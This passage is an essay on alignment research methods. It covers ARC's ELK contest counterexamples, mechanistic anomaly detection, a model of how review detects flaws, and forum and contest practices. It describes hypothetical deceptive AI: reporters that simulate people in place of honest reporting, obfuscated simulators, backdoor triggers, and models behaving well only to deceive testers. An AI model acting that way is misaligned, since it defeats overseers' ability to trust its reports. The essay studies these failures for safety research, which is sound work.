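Some quite simple ideas also required new counterexamples. One was to train a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, starting with a predictor so simple that honest reporting would be the easiest way to answer. Each later reporter would need only a small change from the one before. The breaker had to suppose that a predictor might at some point learn a completely different way of predicting the world, and that adding a human simulator for it would be easier than extending the honest translation.

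Another simple idea was to compress the predictor's state until it was enough to answer questions about the vault but not to reconstruct what the cameras showed. The breaker replied that the most efficient compression might involve simulating a person. ARC admitted that this might not be computationally feasible, and that the proposal did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder.

An entrant could therefore get past the list with a new idea or with extra parts. Nobody compared the complexity of the winning and losing entries, so we don't know how much extra parts helped. The organisers also warned against reading too much into the awards, because they had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and their standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

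### The counterexamples became complicated too

As the builders added parts, the breaker had to imagine stranger reporters. In one family of proposals, the builder would change the predictor's state until the reporter gave a different answer to some question, rerun part of the prediction, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still made sense together. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that checks one fixed place in the predictor's computation. If that place looks normal, the reporter simulates a person as usual. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of a hypothetical situation and simulates what a person would say about that situation. This reporter would pass every consistency test. A reader may find this counterexample about as hard to check as the proposal.

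Some entrants doubted that such cases were plausible. Several had proposed to detect a human simulator by checking whether it could easily be turned into a program for predicting people. ARC answered that the simulator might be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could adapt it to another purpose. One entrant objected that the strongest known kind of obfuscation takes an absurd amount of computation, citing an estimate of 10²⁷ years to scramble a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. ARC replied that scrambling multiplies the computation the simulator needs by a fixed factor, whereas the breaker can suppose that honest translation needs more computation by any factor at all. The entrant conceded that this was enough for the contest, but still expected that in practice another network could read the scrambled one.

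Another entrant insisted that ARC had no counterexample to one of his or her proposals, which was to train a model to generate the predictor's activations *z* from a question *Q* and its answer *A*. To answer a new question, the system would choose the *A* that maximises P(*A*|*Q*) × P(*z*|*Q*,*A*), which is the most likely answer given the activations it observes. An organiser first mistook this for a scheme that steganography would defeat. Most of the effort went into establishing what the proposal was, because the two had been discussing different submissions and the result depended on which type of generative model the entrant had in mind. Once they had settled on a type, the organiser found the proposal more promising than the ones steganography could defeat, and offered only the outline of a possible counterexample.

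The organisers thought the process was productive. Mark Xu wrote in the comments that they were making rapid progress, and put the chance of solving ELK in the worst case at perhaps one in three. Nine months of work had mostly convinced him that no simple trick would work. He did not expect ARC to settle for an easier version until it found a counterexample showing a fundamental reason for the difficulty. A commenter replied that this policy ruled out the most promising solutions. The commenter argued that training data always fit many possible models, so a builder has to assume something about the model's structure, and can't do so if the method must work for every possible model.

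### From ELK to explanations

By late 2022, ARC had changed its approach rather than continuing to add parts to the winning entries. Christiano described the new approach in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would begin with many cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. They would use the predictor's internal workings to explain why it predicts that the diamond will appear, then check whether the same explanation applied to each new case. If a thief had swapped the diamond for a fake, the predictor would still forecast a diamond on camera, but for a different reason, and the check would raise an alarm.

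This plan was easier to summarise than the contest entries but much vaguer. ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. He called his account "not a polished product intended to be understandable to many people". In this case, repeated refutation led to a vague proposal, at least for a time.

Christiano did include tests that a method could clearly fail. In one, an attacker trains a network to misbehave when it receives a secret trigger, and a defender must recognise inputs containing the trigger. The test is hardest if the defender must choose a method before the attacker decides how to hide the trigger. Researchers have since tried anomaly detection on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, published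 by the research group EleutherAI, reports that detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but not on all.

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and volunteered to explain its plans to the public. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he writes that he kept putting this off because he could never describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He left without fully understanding their thinking. By then he gave the ambitious version of the agenda about a 0% chance of working, while his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

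One of Matolcsi's objections is that some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occur together in its training data, and ARC would have to accept this as a brute fact. But if ARC also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it would miss a model that behaved well only to deceive. He could see no principled way to decide which facts needed explaining.

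In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a companion piece, Matolcsi describes a refutation and a repair. In the refutation, a thief attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI saves the diamond with a swarm of its own. Because the diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in training, the detector might raise a false alarm. ARC's answer relied on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to look incoherent. If the AI has hacked two cameras and someone deletes one of the hacks from its plan, one camera will show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Deleting half of an honest plan might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree.

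Matolcsi thought this was clever, but it seemed to him "tacked on" after the original idea failed, with little connection to the rest of the agenda. He invited anyone who knew the history better to correct him. It also had new problems. For example, if a thief hacked the cameras, deleting half of the AI's defence would make an honest plan look like tampering, and ARC had no solution to that. The contest entries followed a similar pattern, in which a repair deals with one counterexample but exposes the proposal to others.

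Matolcsi also found it hard to tell how much he and his colleagues disagreed. He expected frequent false alarms, perhaps whenever a thief used an unfamiliar drill, while they expected them only in more outlandish cases. But nobody had an algorithm or much idea of what one would look like, so he was not sure they were disagreeing about a definite question. Another researcher left a work trial of about three months at ARC convinced that it was presenting two unrelated subjects, logic and statistics, as one theory. The researcher withdrew the main criticism after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the basic ideas differently. An obscure agenda can therefore attract mistaken criticism as well as escape sound criticism.

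### The agenda becomes more definite

In August 2026 Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was leading the organisation again. He said its plan rested mainly on two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thought very likely. The other is that finding the explanation for a trained network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he put at less than even odds. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He called the plan a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and thought that if it was going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months.

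A researcher who had recently returned to ARC also replied to Matolcsi in 2026, saying that ARC's answers to most of his questions were now "less ambiguous, more falsifiable". ARC had stopped trying to decide which facts about a computation need explaining, and now held that all of them do. In 2025 it might have accepted as a brute fact that a queen is worth nine pawns. It now expects to analyse a chess-playing network and predict how much less often the network would win without its queen, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. ARC now accepts brute facts only in the data that a network receives from the outside world, and has not fully worked out how to handle them.

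This response to criticism made the proposal simpler and bolder. Rather than add a rule for sorting facts into two kinds, ARC removed the need for one and accepted a stronger claim that is easier to refute. Christiano acknowledged in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. He said this was obvious because ARC had a fairly precise idea of what it meant by "explain".

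The agenda as a whole still has many parts, five of which Michael Winer lists in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). The most developed is a principle about networks with random settings. It holds that, for any type of network, some method of analysing its internal workings can estimate its average behaviour at least as well as running it on a sample of inputs. ARC already has an algorithm that beats sampling for one standard type. Winer describes the part that deals with trained networks as having "a lot of half-baked thoughts", and thinks that continued failure to solve a simple example would be a serious warning sign. Anomaly detection is now optional and mostly on hold. Winer can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

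Obfuscation, which ARC had raised as an objection to some of the contest entries, also threatens its own plan. If a network's workings could be scrambled beyond recognition, nobody could explain them by studying the finished network. ARC therefore intends to watch the network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This may be a good answer, but it makes the plan harder to use. Matolcsi points out that if a company wanted to build on a model it had already trained, ARC might have to ask it to start from scratch.

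The Alignment Research Center has since launched another contest, with the competition platform AIcrowd, for better ways to estimate the behaviour of random networks. Judges can compare each estimate with the network's actual behaviour, so they don't have to decide whether an entry requires a new counterexample. ELK remains unsolved. The Anthropic study in which AI agents mitigated ten alignment failures excluded tasks that are hard to supervise, such as ELK.

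### Turner's objection to the game

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a more general complaint in reply to Demski's essay on builders and breakers. He thought the game encourages people to accept one speculative danger after another as a fixed constraint, until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and have lost touch with the real problem.

His example was an AI that developers reward for approaching a diamond. A breaker will raise the familiar objection that the AI might learn to pursue only the reward. Turner accepted that this could happen, but he conjectured that a network trained first on ordinary data would already have a concept of diamonds and would not yet be modelling its own training in detail. The early rewards would then train it to pursue diamonds, and it might never come to pursue the reward itself. If so, basic reinforcement learning could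 work. Turner wanted researchers to ask what conditions would make the bad outcome more or less likely, but he often saw them decide that basic reinforcement learning was hopeless and turn to much more complicated schemes.

Demski replied that the builder can make exactly this argument. He compared the game to a search in which the players estimate how promising each option is and return to earlier options when they get stuck. A builder who doubts a counterexample can dispute it, and can run an experiment if the counterexample rests on a testable assumption. He asked why a game with those rules should favour contorted proposals, and wondered whether the problem was how he played it.

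Turner conceded that he had not separated the ideal game from the game as people usually play it, and that he should be criticising the usual practice, which he remembered imperfectly. He agreed that his main point was that players argue about some things they could test.

The complaint still matters despite this concession, because the effect of review on proposals depends on how people conduct it. The ELK contest was stricter than the game Demski defended. Entrants could argue that a feature of the test case was impossible, but they gained nothing by showing that it was unlikely. The entrant who expected obfuscation to fail in practice had a reasonable argument and still had to concede. A builder who can't dismiss a counterexample as unlikely has to design around it, so Turner's complaint applies most strongly to worst-case review.

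Turner and Demski still disagreed about how much experiments could settle. Demski compared testing present networks to inspecting the ground on this side of a hill to learn about the other side. He suspected that a large enough network would contain the beginnings of both motives before training started, so something in the training would have to favour the right one. Turner expected this argument to fail, though he admitted he did not know the theory well enough to be very confident. If Demski is right about experiments, a builder will often have to rely on argument alone, even in a version of the game that allows tests.

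### Ngo on flaws that nobody can spot

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo argues that the search for a proposal can go wrong even when builders take every objection seriously. He thinks the reasons to expect misalignment are very general, because the same pressures that make an AI more capable also tend to make it pursue goals of its own, so a sound proposal has to be an exception. Researchers without a major insight to guide them are more likely to find proposals "where you can no longer spot the flaw" than to find an exception. In most machine learning, people can try variations without much theory and keep those that measurably improve performance. Ngo believes that the same habit in alignment produces plans that are only superficially appealing.

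A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a builder patches a proposal every time critics break it. Each patch has a 2% chance of making the proposal sound and a 10% chance of leaving a flaw that critics can't find. Otherwise critics break it again, and the builder tries another patch. The process ends after about eight patches on average (1/0.12 ≈ 8.3), and the final proposal is sound with probability

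0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 1/6.

A more persistent builder does no better, because the result depends only on the ratio of the two chances. An insight that raised the 2% to 10% would raise the probability of soundness to 1/2. If the patches made the proposal harder to analyse and raised the 10% to 20%, the probability would fall to 1/11. These figures are invented, and the model treats patches as independent, whereas real builders learn from earlier failures. That learning is much of what Christiano hopes to get from the game.

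The ELK contest did not reach the stage that Ngo describes. ARC had a counterexample to every main family of proposals, including the elaborate ones, so adding parts to a proposal could win an entrant a larger prize but did not stop critics from finding a flaw. However, the organisers had worked on the problem full time for months, and most proposals will not have critics who are so well prepared.

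Ngo thinks people can usually recognise a real breakthrough by an insight that they find compelling once they hear it, even before they know whether it is correct. His examples include Einstein's idea that time is relative. He also cites Aaronson's advice on claimed proofs of P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Aaronson says one sign of a wrong proof is the lack of a coherent overview of how it overcomes the obstacles that defeated earlier attempts. When Ngo asked Christiano which part of the ELK plan would handle the difficult task of matching an AI's concepts to human ones, Christiano's main answer was that this might turn out to be easy, and Ngo was very sceptical.

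Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, objected that great insights look clean only in retrospect. Scientists often reach them through confused and mistaken ideas, which Ngo's test would have eliminated early. Ngo largely agreed, and had already named some exceptions. When Alan Turing first described his abstract computing machine, a sensible reader might have thought it was a complicated mess.

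Eric Drexler, who has proposed developing advanced AI as a collection of specialised services, made a different objection. He sees alignment as engineering, and engineers usually succeed by improving and combining many components. Spaceflight required no single compelling insight, and it would be a mistake to ask which part of a rocket solved the problem. On this view a sound alignment proposal might well be complicated, and Ngo allows that alignment could turn out to be mostly engineering. But rocket engineers can test each component and then launch the whole rocket without a crew. Nobody has an equally safe way to test a complete scheme for controlling a system more capable than people, so each added component gives critics more to check by argument.

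## What does it show when a proposal survives review?

A proposal that survives review may be sound, or it may have a flaw that the critics missed. The detection rate is the probability that review finds a flaw in a proposal that has one. Survival is good evidence that a proposal is sound if this rate is close to 100%, but only weak evidence if it is low.

Suppose that a share *f* of proposals are flawed and that review has a detection rate of *d*. Critics then break a share *fd* of all proposals, and the remaining 1 − *fd* survive. If critics never break a sound proposal, all the sound ones are among the survivors, so the chance that a survivor is sound is

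(1 − *f*) / (1 − *fd*).

### One hundred clear proposals and one hundred obscure ones

In an invented example, 95 of 100 clear proposals and 95 of 100 obscure ones are flawed. Critics find 90% of the flaws in the clear proposals but only 10% of those in the obscure ones.

In the clear group, critics break 85.5 proposals on average. That leaves 9.5 flawed proposals and 5 sound ones, so 34% of the 14.5 survivors are sound. In the obscure group, critics break 9.5 proposals on average, which leaves 85.5 flawed proposals and 5 sound ones, so 5.5% of the 90.5 survivors are sound.

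Obscure proposals therefore make up 86% of all survivors, although the two groups started out equally good. Counting survivors would make the obscure approach look about six times as successful as the clear one. A survivor picked at random has a 9.5% chance of being sound, compared with 34% for one picked from only the clear survivors.

The effect misleads people who count surviving proposals without allowing for the detection rate, *d*. Surviving review multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by 1/(1 − *d*). The odds start at 1 to 19 for both clear and obscure proposals. Survival multiplies them by 10 for a clear proposal, but by only 1.11 for an obscure one. If nobody has reviewed a proposal, *d* is zero and the odds don't change.

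| Detection rate | Survivors per 100, if 95 are flawed | Share of survivors that are sound | Same share, if only 50 are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 90.5 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 50% | 52.5 | 9.5% | 67% |
| 90% | 14.5 | 34% | 91% |
| 99% | 6 | 84% | 99% |

The assumption that 95% are flawed may be roughly right by the worst-case standard of the ELK contest, whose organisers had counterexamples to families covering about 90% of the entries. A detection rate of 90% may be too high. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical alignment research, because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is more worried about conceptual research, which includes much of the argument for any plan to align systems that do not exist yet. If critics found only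 half the flaws in clear proposals, a clear survivor would have a 9.5% chance of being sound, only slightly better than 5.5%.

### Could obscure proposals be better to begin with?

For obscure proposals that survive review to be as trustworthy as clear ones that survive, about 32% of obscure proposals would have to be sound before review, compared with 5% of clear ones.

If a vague proposal has eight possible versions, each with an independent 5% chance of working, the version a developer builds has only a 5% chance unless the proposal or its critics help the developer choose among them. Without that help, the proposal falls short of 32%, even though there is a 34% chance that at least one version works.

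Complexity could make matters worse. Suppose a proposal works only if all its parts work, and one with three parts has a 5% chance of working. A proposal with six equally reliable and independent parts would have a chance of 0.05², or 0.25%, and at a detection rate of 10% only about one survivor in 360 would be sound. But some parts are backups or repairs, which make a proposal more likely to work, and a defender of a complicated proposal could reasonably argue that its extra parts are of this kind. Those parts would have to help a great deal, though, to make up for the difference in detection rates.

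### What the model leaves out

Anyone who wants to allow for *d* has to estimate it, and a record of refutations isn't enough to do that, because the number of proposals critics broke depends on the product *fd*. If critics broke 9.5 obscure proposals out of 100, they may have missed nine-tenths of the flawed proposals in a group where 95% were flawed. They could also have found nine-tenths of the flawed proposals in a group where only about 11% were flawed, in which case 99% of the survivors would be sound.

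Other evidence can help to show whether a proposal survived review because it is sound or because the reviewers missed its flaws. Experimenters can plant errors in a text and count how many the reviewers find. With an alignment proposal, one can at least ask whether its critics agree about what it would do in a simple case. If they don't, they would probably miss a flaw in a harder case.

The detection rate also depends on how much review a proposal gets. Wei Dai raised this concern when he and Christiano compared research programmes. If each review of an obscure proposal had an independent 10% chance of finding its flaw, the proposal would need 22 reviews to reach the 90% detection rate that a clear proposal reaches with one. Reviewers with similar training may all miss the same flaw, so even 22 might not be enough.

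Critics can also reject sound proposals, because they misunderstand them or insist on a worst-case standard that a workable method cannot meet. If critics break a share *e* of the sound proposals, survival multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by (1 − *e*)/(1 − *d*). If they break half the sound clear proposals and none of the sound obscure ones, the share of clear survivors that are sound falls from 34% to 21%, still nearly four times the share for obscure survivors. The two shares would be equal only if critics broke about 89% of the sound clear proposals, almost the same as the 90% of flawed ones they break, and review would then barely distinguish sound clear proposals from flawed ones.

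The model also treats all flaws alike, though one might waste some computing power and another might let an AI deceive its operators. If critics find serious flaws more easily than minor ones, counting the flawed clear proposals that survive overstates their danger, while the obscure survivors still include many with serious flaws. It is unclear whether critics do find serious flaws more easily in alignment, because an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its testers is one of the most serious failures and also one of the hardest to find.

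### What a refutation is worth

So far, broken proposals have dropped out, but authors can often use a counterexample to improve their work. Suppose one in five of the flaws found leads to a successful repair. In the clear group, critics found 85.5 flaws, which gives about 17 repaired proposals and, with the original 5, about 22 sound ones. In the obscure group, they found 9.5 flaws, which gives about 2 repaired proposals and about 7 sound ones in total.

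If authors abandon the proposals they can't repair, 70% of the remaining clear proposals are sound, compared with 7.5% of the obscure ones. The 70% is probably too optimistic, because a repair can also hide a flaw, as Richard Ngo feared. If another one in five attempted repairs left a flaw that critics missed, that share would fall to about 45%.

Most of the sound proposals in the clear group are therefore repaired versions of ones that reviewers refuted. Someone has to stay to make those repairs. If funders saw 85 broken proposals and moved their money to the obscure group, they would lose about 17 sound proposals that the criticism had made possible.

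### Proposals that look good and proposals that are good

The results depend heavily on how rare sound proposals are. John Wentworth argued in 2022 that they could be extremely rare among proposals that look convincing. He was commenting on *Alignment MVP*, in which Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested that people might not need to solve the whole alignment problem themselves and could aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to help them find better methods. People would then have to judge proposals they might not have been able to invent.

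Wentworth asked readers to imagine every possible ten-page document and pick out those that a human evaluator would consider good alignment proposals. Actually being good is an additional, complicated requirement, and in such a large set each requirement of that kind eliminates nearly all the remaining candidates. He concluded that only an exponentially small fraction of the documents that look good can actually be good.

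Another commenter illustrated this with numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ documents looked promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them were correct, one chosen at random would have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being correct. Choosing the most impressive-looking ones would not help, because that does not select for truth.

In the formula, this corresponds to an *f* extremely close to 1. Good reviewers can't make up for that. If one proposal in a million were sound and reviewers caught 99% of the flawed ones, only about one survivor in 10,000 would be sound.

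Christiano objected that the argument also applies to documents written by people. It would imply that nearly everything alignment researchers write is persuasive but wrong, which he considered "kind of true and kind of not true". He thought counting possible documents was a poor way to estimate how often real authors are right.

Wentworth replied that human authors know how they arrived at a proposal and can rely on that process as well as on the finished text. They can also explain their reasoning to readers who know what to look for. He expected this to work much less well for an AI, which might find it easier to invent a line of reasoning that people can follow than to reason that way itself.

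Given this reply, we can infer little from counting documents about proposals by people who are trying to understand the problem, because they don't choose at random from all the documents that look good. We can infer more about a search that rewards looking convincing. An AI trained on reviewers' approval would search this way, and so, to a lesser extent, would an author who kept changing a proposal until the objections stopped.

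Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about how much good reviewers help. Christiano accepted that in a short evaluation it is obviously easier to fool people than to do good work. But he thought good work would soon become the easier way to pass if the evaluation was long and well-informed critics could point out holes. Dai was less hopeful. He thought people tend to accept informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws, and asked how anyone would know when it was safe to stop looking for them.

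Leike agreed that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-generated proposals from bad ones that looked good. He hoped that AI assistance would help them. He also pointed out that rejecting the bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, because an AI can always generate more. The arithmetic supports this last point. Suppose that stricter review of the 100 clear proposals caught 99% of the flawed ones instead of 90%, but also rejected half the sound ones. Only about 3.5 proposals would survive, but 72% of them would be sound, up from 34%.

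Leike's point assumes that reviewers can raise the detection rate by being strict. If they reject obscure proposals because they can't follow them, they will reject sound and flawed ones at much the same rate. They will accept fewer proposals, but the ones they accept will be no more trustworthy.

The anonymous forum question *fake alignment solutions????* describes the most worrying case. Researchers find a complicated but elegant solution, several leading experts study it for a long time without finding a flaw, and a weak AI built with it behaves well. The questioner would still hesitate to use it on a superintelligence, because they suspect there are dozens of fake solutions for every real one. Nobody answered the question. In the example with 200 proposals, about 17 flawed proposals survive review for every sound one in the obscure group, but only about two do in the clear group. The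 suspicion is therefore fairly reasonable for a solution that experts can barely follow, but probably too pessimistic for one they understand well. The successful test on a weak AI should also raise confidence somewhat, but not by much if the feared flaw appears only in stronger systems.

### A website that ranked plans by their criticisms

AI-Plans.com tried to rank alignment plans publicly by the criticism they received. Its founder, Kabir Kumar, wanted newcomers to be able to find the plans and the objections to them in one place. AI-Plans' *Ranked contributable compendium of alignment plans*, a 2023 funding application, describes the original design. Users would vote on criticisms, and the site would rank each plan by the total score of the criticisms against it, with the lowest total at the top. The top plan would win a monthly cash prize.

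Under this rule, a plan that nobody had criticised would have a total of zero and go to the top, and it could even win the prize. Kumar hoped the prize would show how hard alignment is, because it would offer money to anyone who could produce a plan with fewer problems. But the site could count only the problems that someone had found, so an author could also do well by writing a plan that nobody wanted to read.

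The application's remedy was to give critics the most points for criticising plans that had attracted little criticism so far. This should help, but the bonus might have to be large. With the detection rates in the earlier example, a critic has an 85.5% chance of breaking a clear plan and a 9.5% chance of breaking an obscure one. Critics would have to earn nine times as many points for breaking the obscure plan to make it equally rewarding, and more if it took longer to read.

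By January 2024, AI-Plans scored plans differently. It divided critiques into strengths and vulnerabilities, and a plan's score was the total votes for its strengths minus the total for its vulnerabilities. Votes from more trusted users counted for more. New plans still started at the top.

Suppose a clear plan has one strength with 12 votes and two vulnerabilities with 10 votes each, while nobody has commented on an obscure plan. The obscure plan ranks higher under both the original rule and the later one. Under the original rule, the clear plan has 20 points against it and the obscure plan has none. Under the later rule, the clear plan scores 12 − 20 = −8 and the obscure plan scores zero.

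The later rule is still an improvement, because a plan that critics have examined can overtake an unexamined one if they find enough to praise. But this seems to have been rare, since one person who later looked at the site found only one plan with a score above zero. A plan with no critiques would have scored higher than any plan with a negative total, even without the special treatment for new plans.

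Adding up votes also ignores how serious a flaw is. Five modest strengths with 6 votes each would outweigh a fatal counterexample with 20 votes, leaving the plan with a score of 10. In Christiano's game, that one counterexample would be enough to reject the plan.

It makes sense to put new plans at the top because critics are more likely to see them there, and the ranking then corrects itself if enough critics come. In January 2024 AI-Plans reported more than 100 plans and more than 150 critiques. If 150 critiques were spread at random over 100 plans, about 22 plans would have none. The real number may have been higher, since well-known plans, such as the OpenAI and DeepMind work whose detailed critiques AI-Plans advertised, probably attracted more than their share. An earlier application from AI-Plans mentions over 180 plans, and 150 critiques spread at random over 180 plans would leave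 about 43% with none.

AI-Plans held contests called Critique-a-Thons to find more critics. The first two attracted over 110 entries, and judges assessed entries without knowing who had written them. Authors could also choose critiques to address and publish a new version of their plan, which encouraged the kind of repair that makes refutation valuable.

People drew conclusions from the site that its scores could not support. Greg Colbourn, who backed the January 2024 application, thought the site helped show that there were basically no viable plans for avoiding disaster if advanced AI came soon. That may be true, but a long list of vulnerabilities doesn't establish it, because the list is not evidence about plans that nobody has broken. Kumar's own application included a warning about the opposite mistake. If a promising plan reached the top, a rich and incautious person might spend a lot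 of money using it to build a superintelligence.

The site never became important enough to cause that problem. Austin Chen, who distributed grants through the funding platform Manifund, doubted in 2023 that many people would use it, because such a site is of little use until it has users. He was more positive by January 2024 and approved the project. But a later event, AI-Plans' *Alignathon*, which asked people to submit plans for solving "the hard part of alignment", listed only seven people as going. In *Kabir Kumar's Shortform*, Kumar now says that AI-Plans makes courses that help companies' lawyers sue AI developers and negotiate contracts with them, and that alignment research has become "a much lower priority".

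## Are proposals that nobody can analyse spared or ignored?

AI-Plans ranked uncriticised plans at the top, but a plan may have escaped criticism because nobody read it. The opposing argument is that obscurity doesn't help an author, because other researchers ignore a proposal they can't analyse, so it never improves.

Critics may ignore obscure proposals because their time is limited and they prefer proposals on which they are likely to get a result. Suppose a critic needs two hours to review a clear proposal and ten to review an obscure one, and, as in the earlier example, has an 85.5% chance of breaking the clear one and a 9.5% chance of breaking the obscure one. In ten hours, the critic would break an average of about 4.3 clear proposals or 0.095 obscure ones, a ratio of 45 to 1. A critic who only wants to find flaws will therefore leave the obscure proposal until last. Its author gets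 no reply and doesn't learn where the proposal fails, so the next version has the same flaw.

These steps are plausible, but they don't show that the author loses anything compared with rivals whose proposals critics have broken. That depends on whether others withhold trust and money from a proposal until someone has checked it.

### Trusted, dismissed or unread

A proposal may have no published counterexample because experts studied it and were convinced, because they read enough to decide it didn't deserve an answer, or because they never opened it. These cases look the same to an outsider, but obscurity helps the author only if people end up trusting the proposal. Wei Dai's denial that MIRI was getting a "free pass" implies that critics had largely dismissed coherent extrapolated volition as too vague, without needing a counterexample.

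Authors often can't tell whether critics have spared their proposals or ignored them. *Joseph Chu's Shortform* describes an idea for aligning AI systems even after deployment, in the hope that enough of them would form an alliance able to defeat the unaligned ones. Chu published a simulation with its code and acknowledged the obvious objection that the simulation is probably too simple. The idea seemed neglected, but Chu didn't know whether more competent people had already discarded it as bad. Anyone can run the code, so vagueness probably doesn't fully explain the neglect. Little-known authors may struggle to find critics however clearly they write.

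A newcomer whose post LessWrong rejected had a similar complaint. They had posted there because they didn't expect to get feedback on a personal blog, and they asked critics to explain any mistakes at a level they could follow.

Well-known authors have more patient readers. Richard Ngo says it took him "ages" to work through his thoughts on Hubinger's posts about myopic AI systems, which care only about the near future. He says he would have known immediately why he disagreed if he had known which claim the argument depended on. By contrast, Ngo took one sentence to reject the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea that an AI will accept correction if it is uncertain about human preferences. He praised Russell for stating the idea so clearly that the disagreement was obvious. The less clear proposal got more of Ngo's time, the reverse of what the neglect argument predicts.

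### Contests and their screeners

A contest gives its judges a reason to read entries they would otherwise skip. The AI Alignment Prize (2017 to 2019) received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds and rewarded 6, 5, 2 and 4 people. The share of entries that won was 15% in the first round and 40% in the last, yet the number of entries fell. The organisers blamed the prize's lack of prestige and the time it took to run.

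One participant guessed that about 30 people had tried once and given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. Others thought the money went to people who would have done the work anyway. Someone suggested that beginners needed smaller, more gradual rewards. These explanations don't directly concern obscurity, but a beginner who sees only a list of winners doesn't learn which step of their own proposal failed.

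The prize did lead one researcher to explain her work more fully. Vanessa Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without a non-trivial theorem. She said that without the prize, she probably would not have written an essay setting out her whole research agenda, or would have written it much later.

A later contest, the AI Alignment Awards, asked entrants to start with 500 words. The organisers planned to give feedback on promising ideas and invite longer versions, which would save entrants from formalising unpromising ones. If too many entries arrived, undergraduates and graduate students would screen them and pass only those above a cutoff to the senior judges.

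The word limit probably works against complicated proposals more than vague ones, because vague ones are short enough to fit. The screening could work against both, because a student who can't follow an entry has little reason to pass it on. As an invented example, if students passed 80% of the sound clear entries but only 30% of the sound obscure ones, the senior judges would never see 70% of the sound obscure entries.

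The organisers of the ELK contest answered every main family of proposals with a counterexample, so even entrants with elaborate proposals could find out what was wrong with their ideas.

### Forum rules on AI-written proposals

Chatbots have made long proposals quick to write, but a critic still needs hours to check one. A commenter in *Raemon's Shortform*, a discussion thread by a LessWrong moderator, repeats a figure of 10–20 chatbot-driven submissions a day. Spending 20 minutes looking for the flaw in each would take a moderator three to seven hours a day.

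In 2025 LessWrong's moderators barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. They told established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words (an hour for a 3,000-word proposal), to vouch for the result, and to leave out anything they didn't understand. In March 2026 LessWrong began to require labels on AI-written passages and extended automatic rejection to established users whose posts score too high on an AI-text detector. The moderators said they would also lower the threshold for rejection. One of them described a "daily deluge" of new users who vouch for their posts but are mostly submitting "slop".

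The moderators' main reason is that an author who let a chatbot write a claim may have to admit, if a reader asks why they are so confident of it, that they aren't. The builder-and-breaker game can't continue with such an author, because the builder has to explain what the proposal means and defend it.

However, the detector measures how a post is written, not whether a critic can analyse it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, dictates rough drafts, has an AI model tidy them in his own style, and edits the result. He worried that the rule would force him to label several widely read posts as AI-written, but the moderators found that the detector scored them all at zero. A vague proposal in human prose would also pass, while a sound one in a chatbot's prose might fail before any critic had considered its argument.

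The moderators come close to making the neglect argument in one of the site's standard rejection notices. They write that most of the AI essays they receive don't make very clear arguments, and that "we don't have time to review them all thoroughly". They advise authors to write something short that focuses on their strongest argument.

The EA Forum (2026) chose to label posts for AI use automatically instead of rejecting them. Its moderators had previously relied on authors to disclose their use of AI, and found that some claimed to have substantially edited posts that had taken little effort. Labels leave the decision to readers, who may be no more patient. One daily reader complained of 15–20 posts a day, mostly with long, vague titles. This reader assumes that a long, complicated post by a new user with no upvotes is AI-generated and a waste of time. A complicated proposal that an unknown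 person wrote themselves will look much the same.

Some authors now get their criticism from AI models. An engineering student whose new ethical framework LessWrong rejected said it had withstood "stress tests" by Gemini, Claude and GPT, and asked human readers for criticism. Passing such a test means little unless the models would have found and reported any flaw. A commenter on the 2025 rules had a better experience asking a model how a particular kind of alignment researcher would respond to a draft. The draft improved a great deal, and the commenter decided not to publish it.

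### A research field accused of obscurity

In 2026 a newcomer to alignment research compared agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents that includes MIRI's programme, to continental philosophy. The newcomer had studied French theory at college and had found it satisfying to decode the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who expressed his claims in algebraic symbols. Parts of agent foundations gave the newcomer the same feeling. The arguments seemed to move through a series of metaphors, and the newcomer struggled to work out which assumptions they rested on.

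One example was Andrew Critch's work on boundaries. Critch begins with an employee who keeps work separate from home life. He later defines a boundary using a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. The newcomer liked the original idea but worried that the mathematics made it look more precise than it was. Formalising a vague idea makes it clearer only if the formal version keeps what made the idea useful. Otherwise, critics have more to check and learn little about the original idea.

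Several commenters disagreed. One listed alignment theorists who write precisely, including Christiano and Kosoy, and objected that the newcomer's own points lacked examples. Another saw a tension between accusing a field of too little rigour and of too much formalism. Nobody in the exchange identified a case where one of the theories gives a wrong answer, so the newcomer's complaint was similar in kind to Dai's criticism of CEV.

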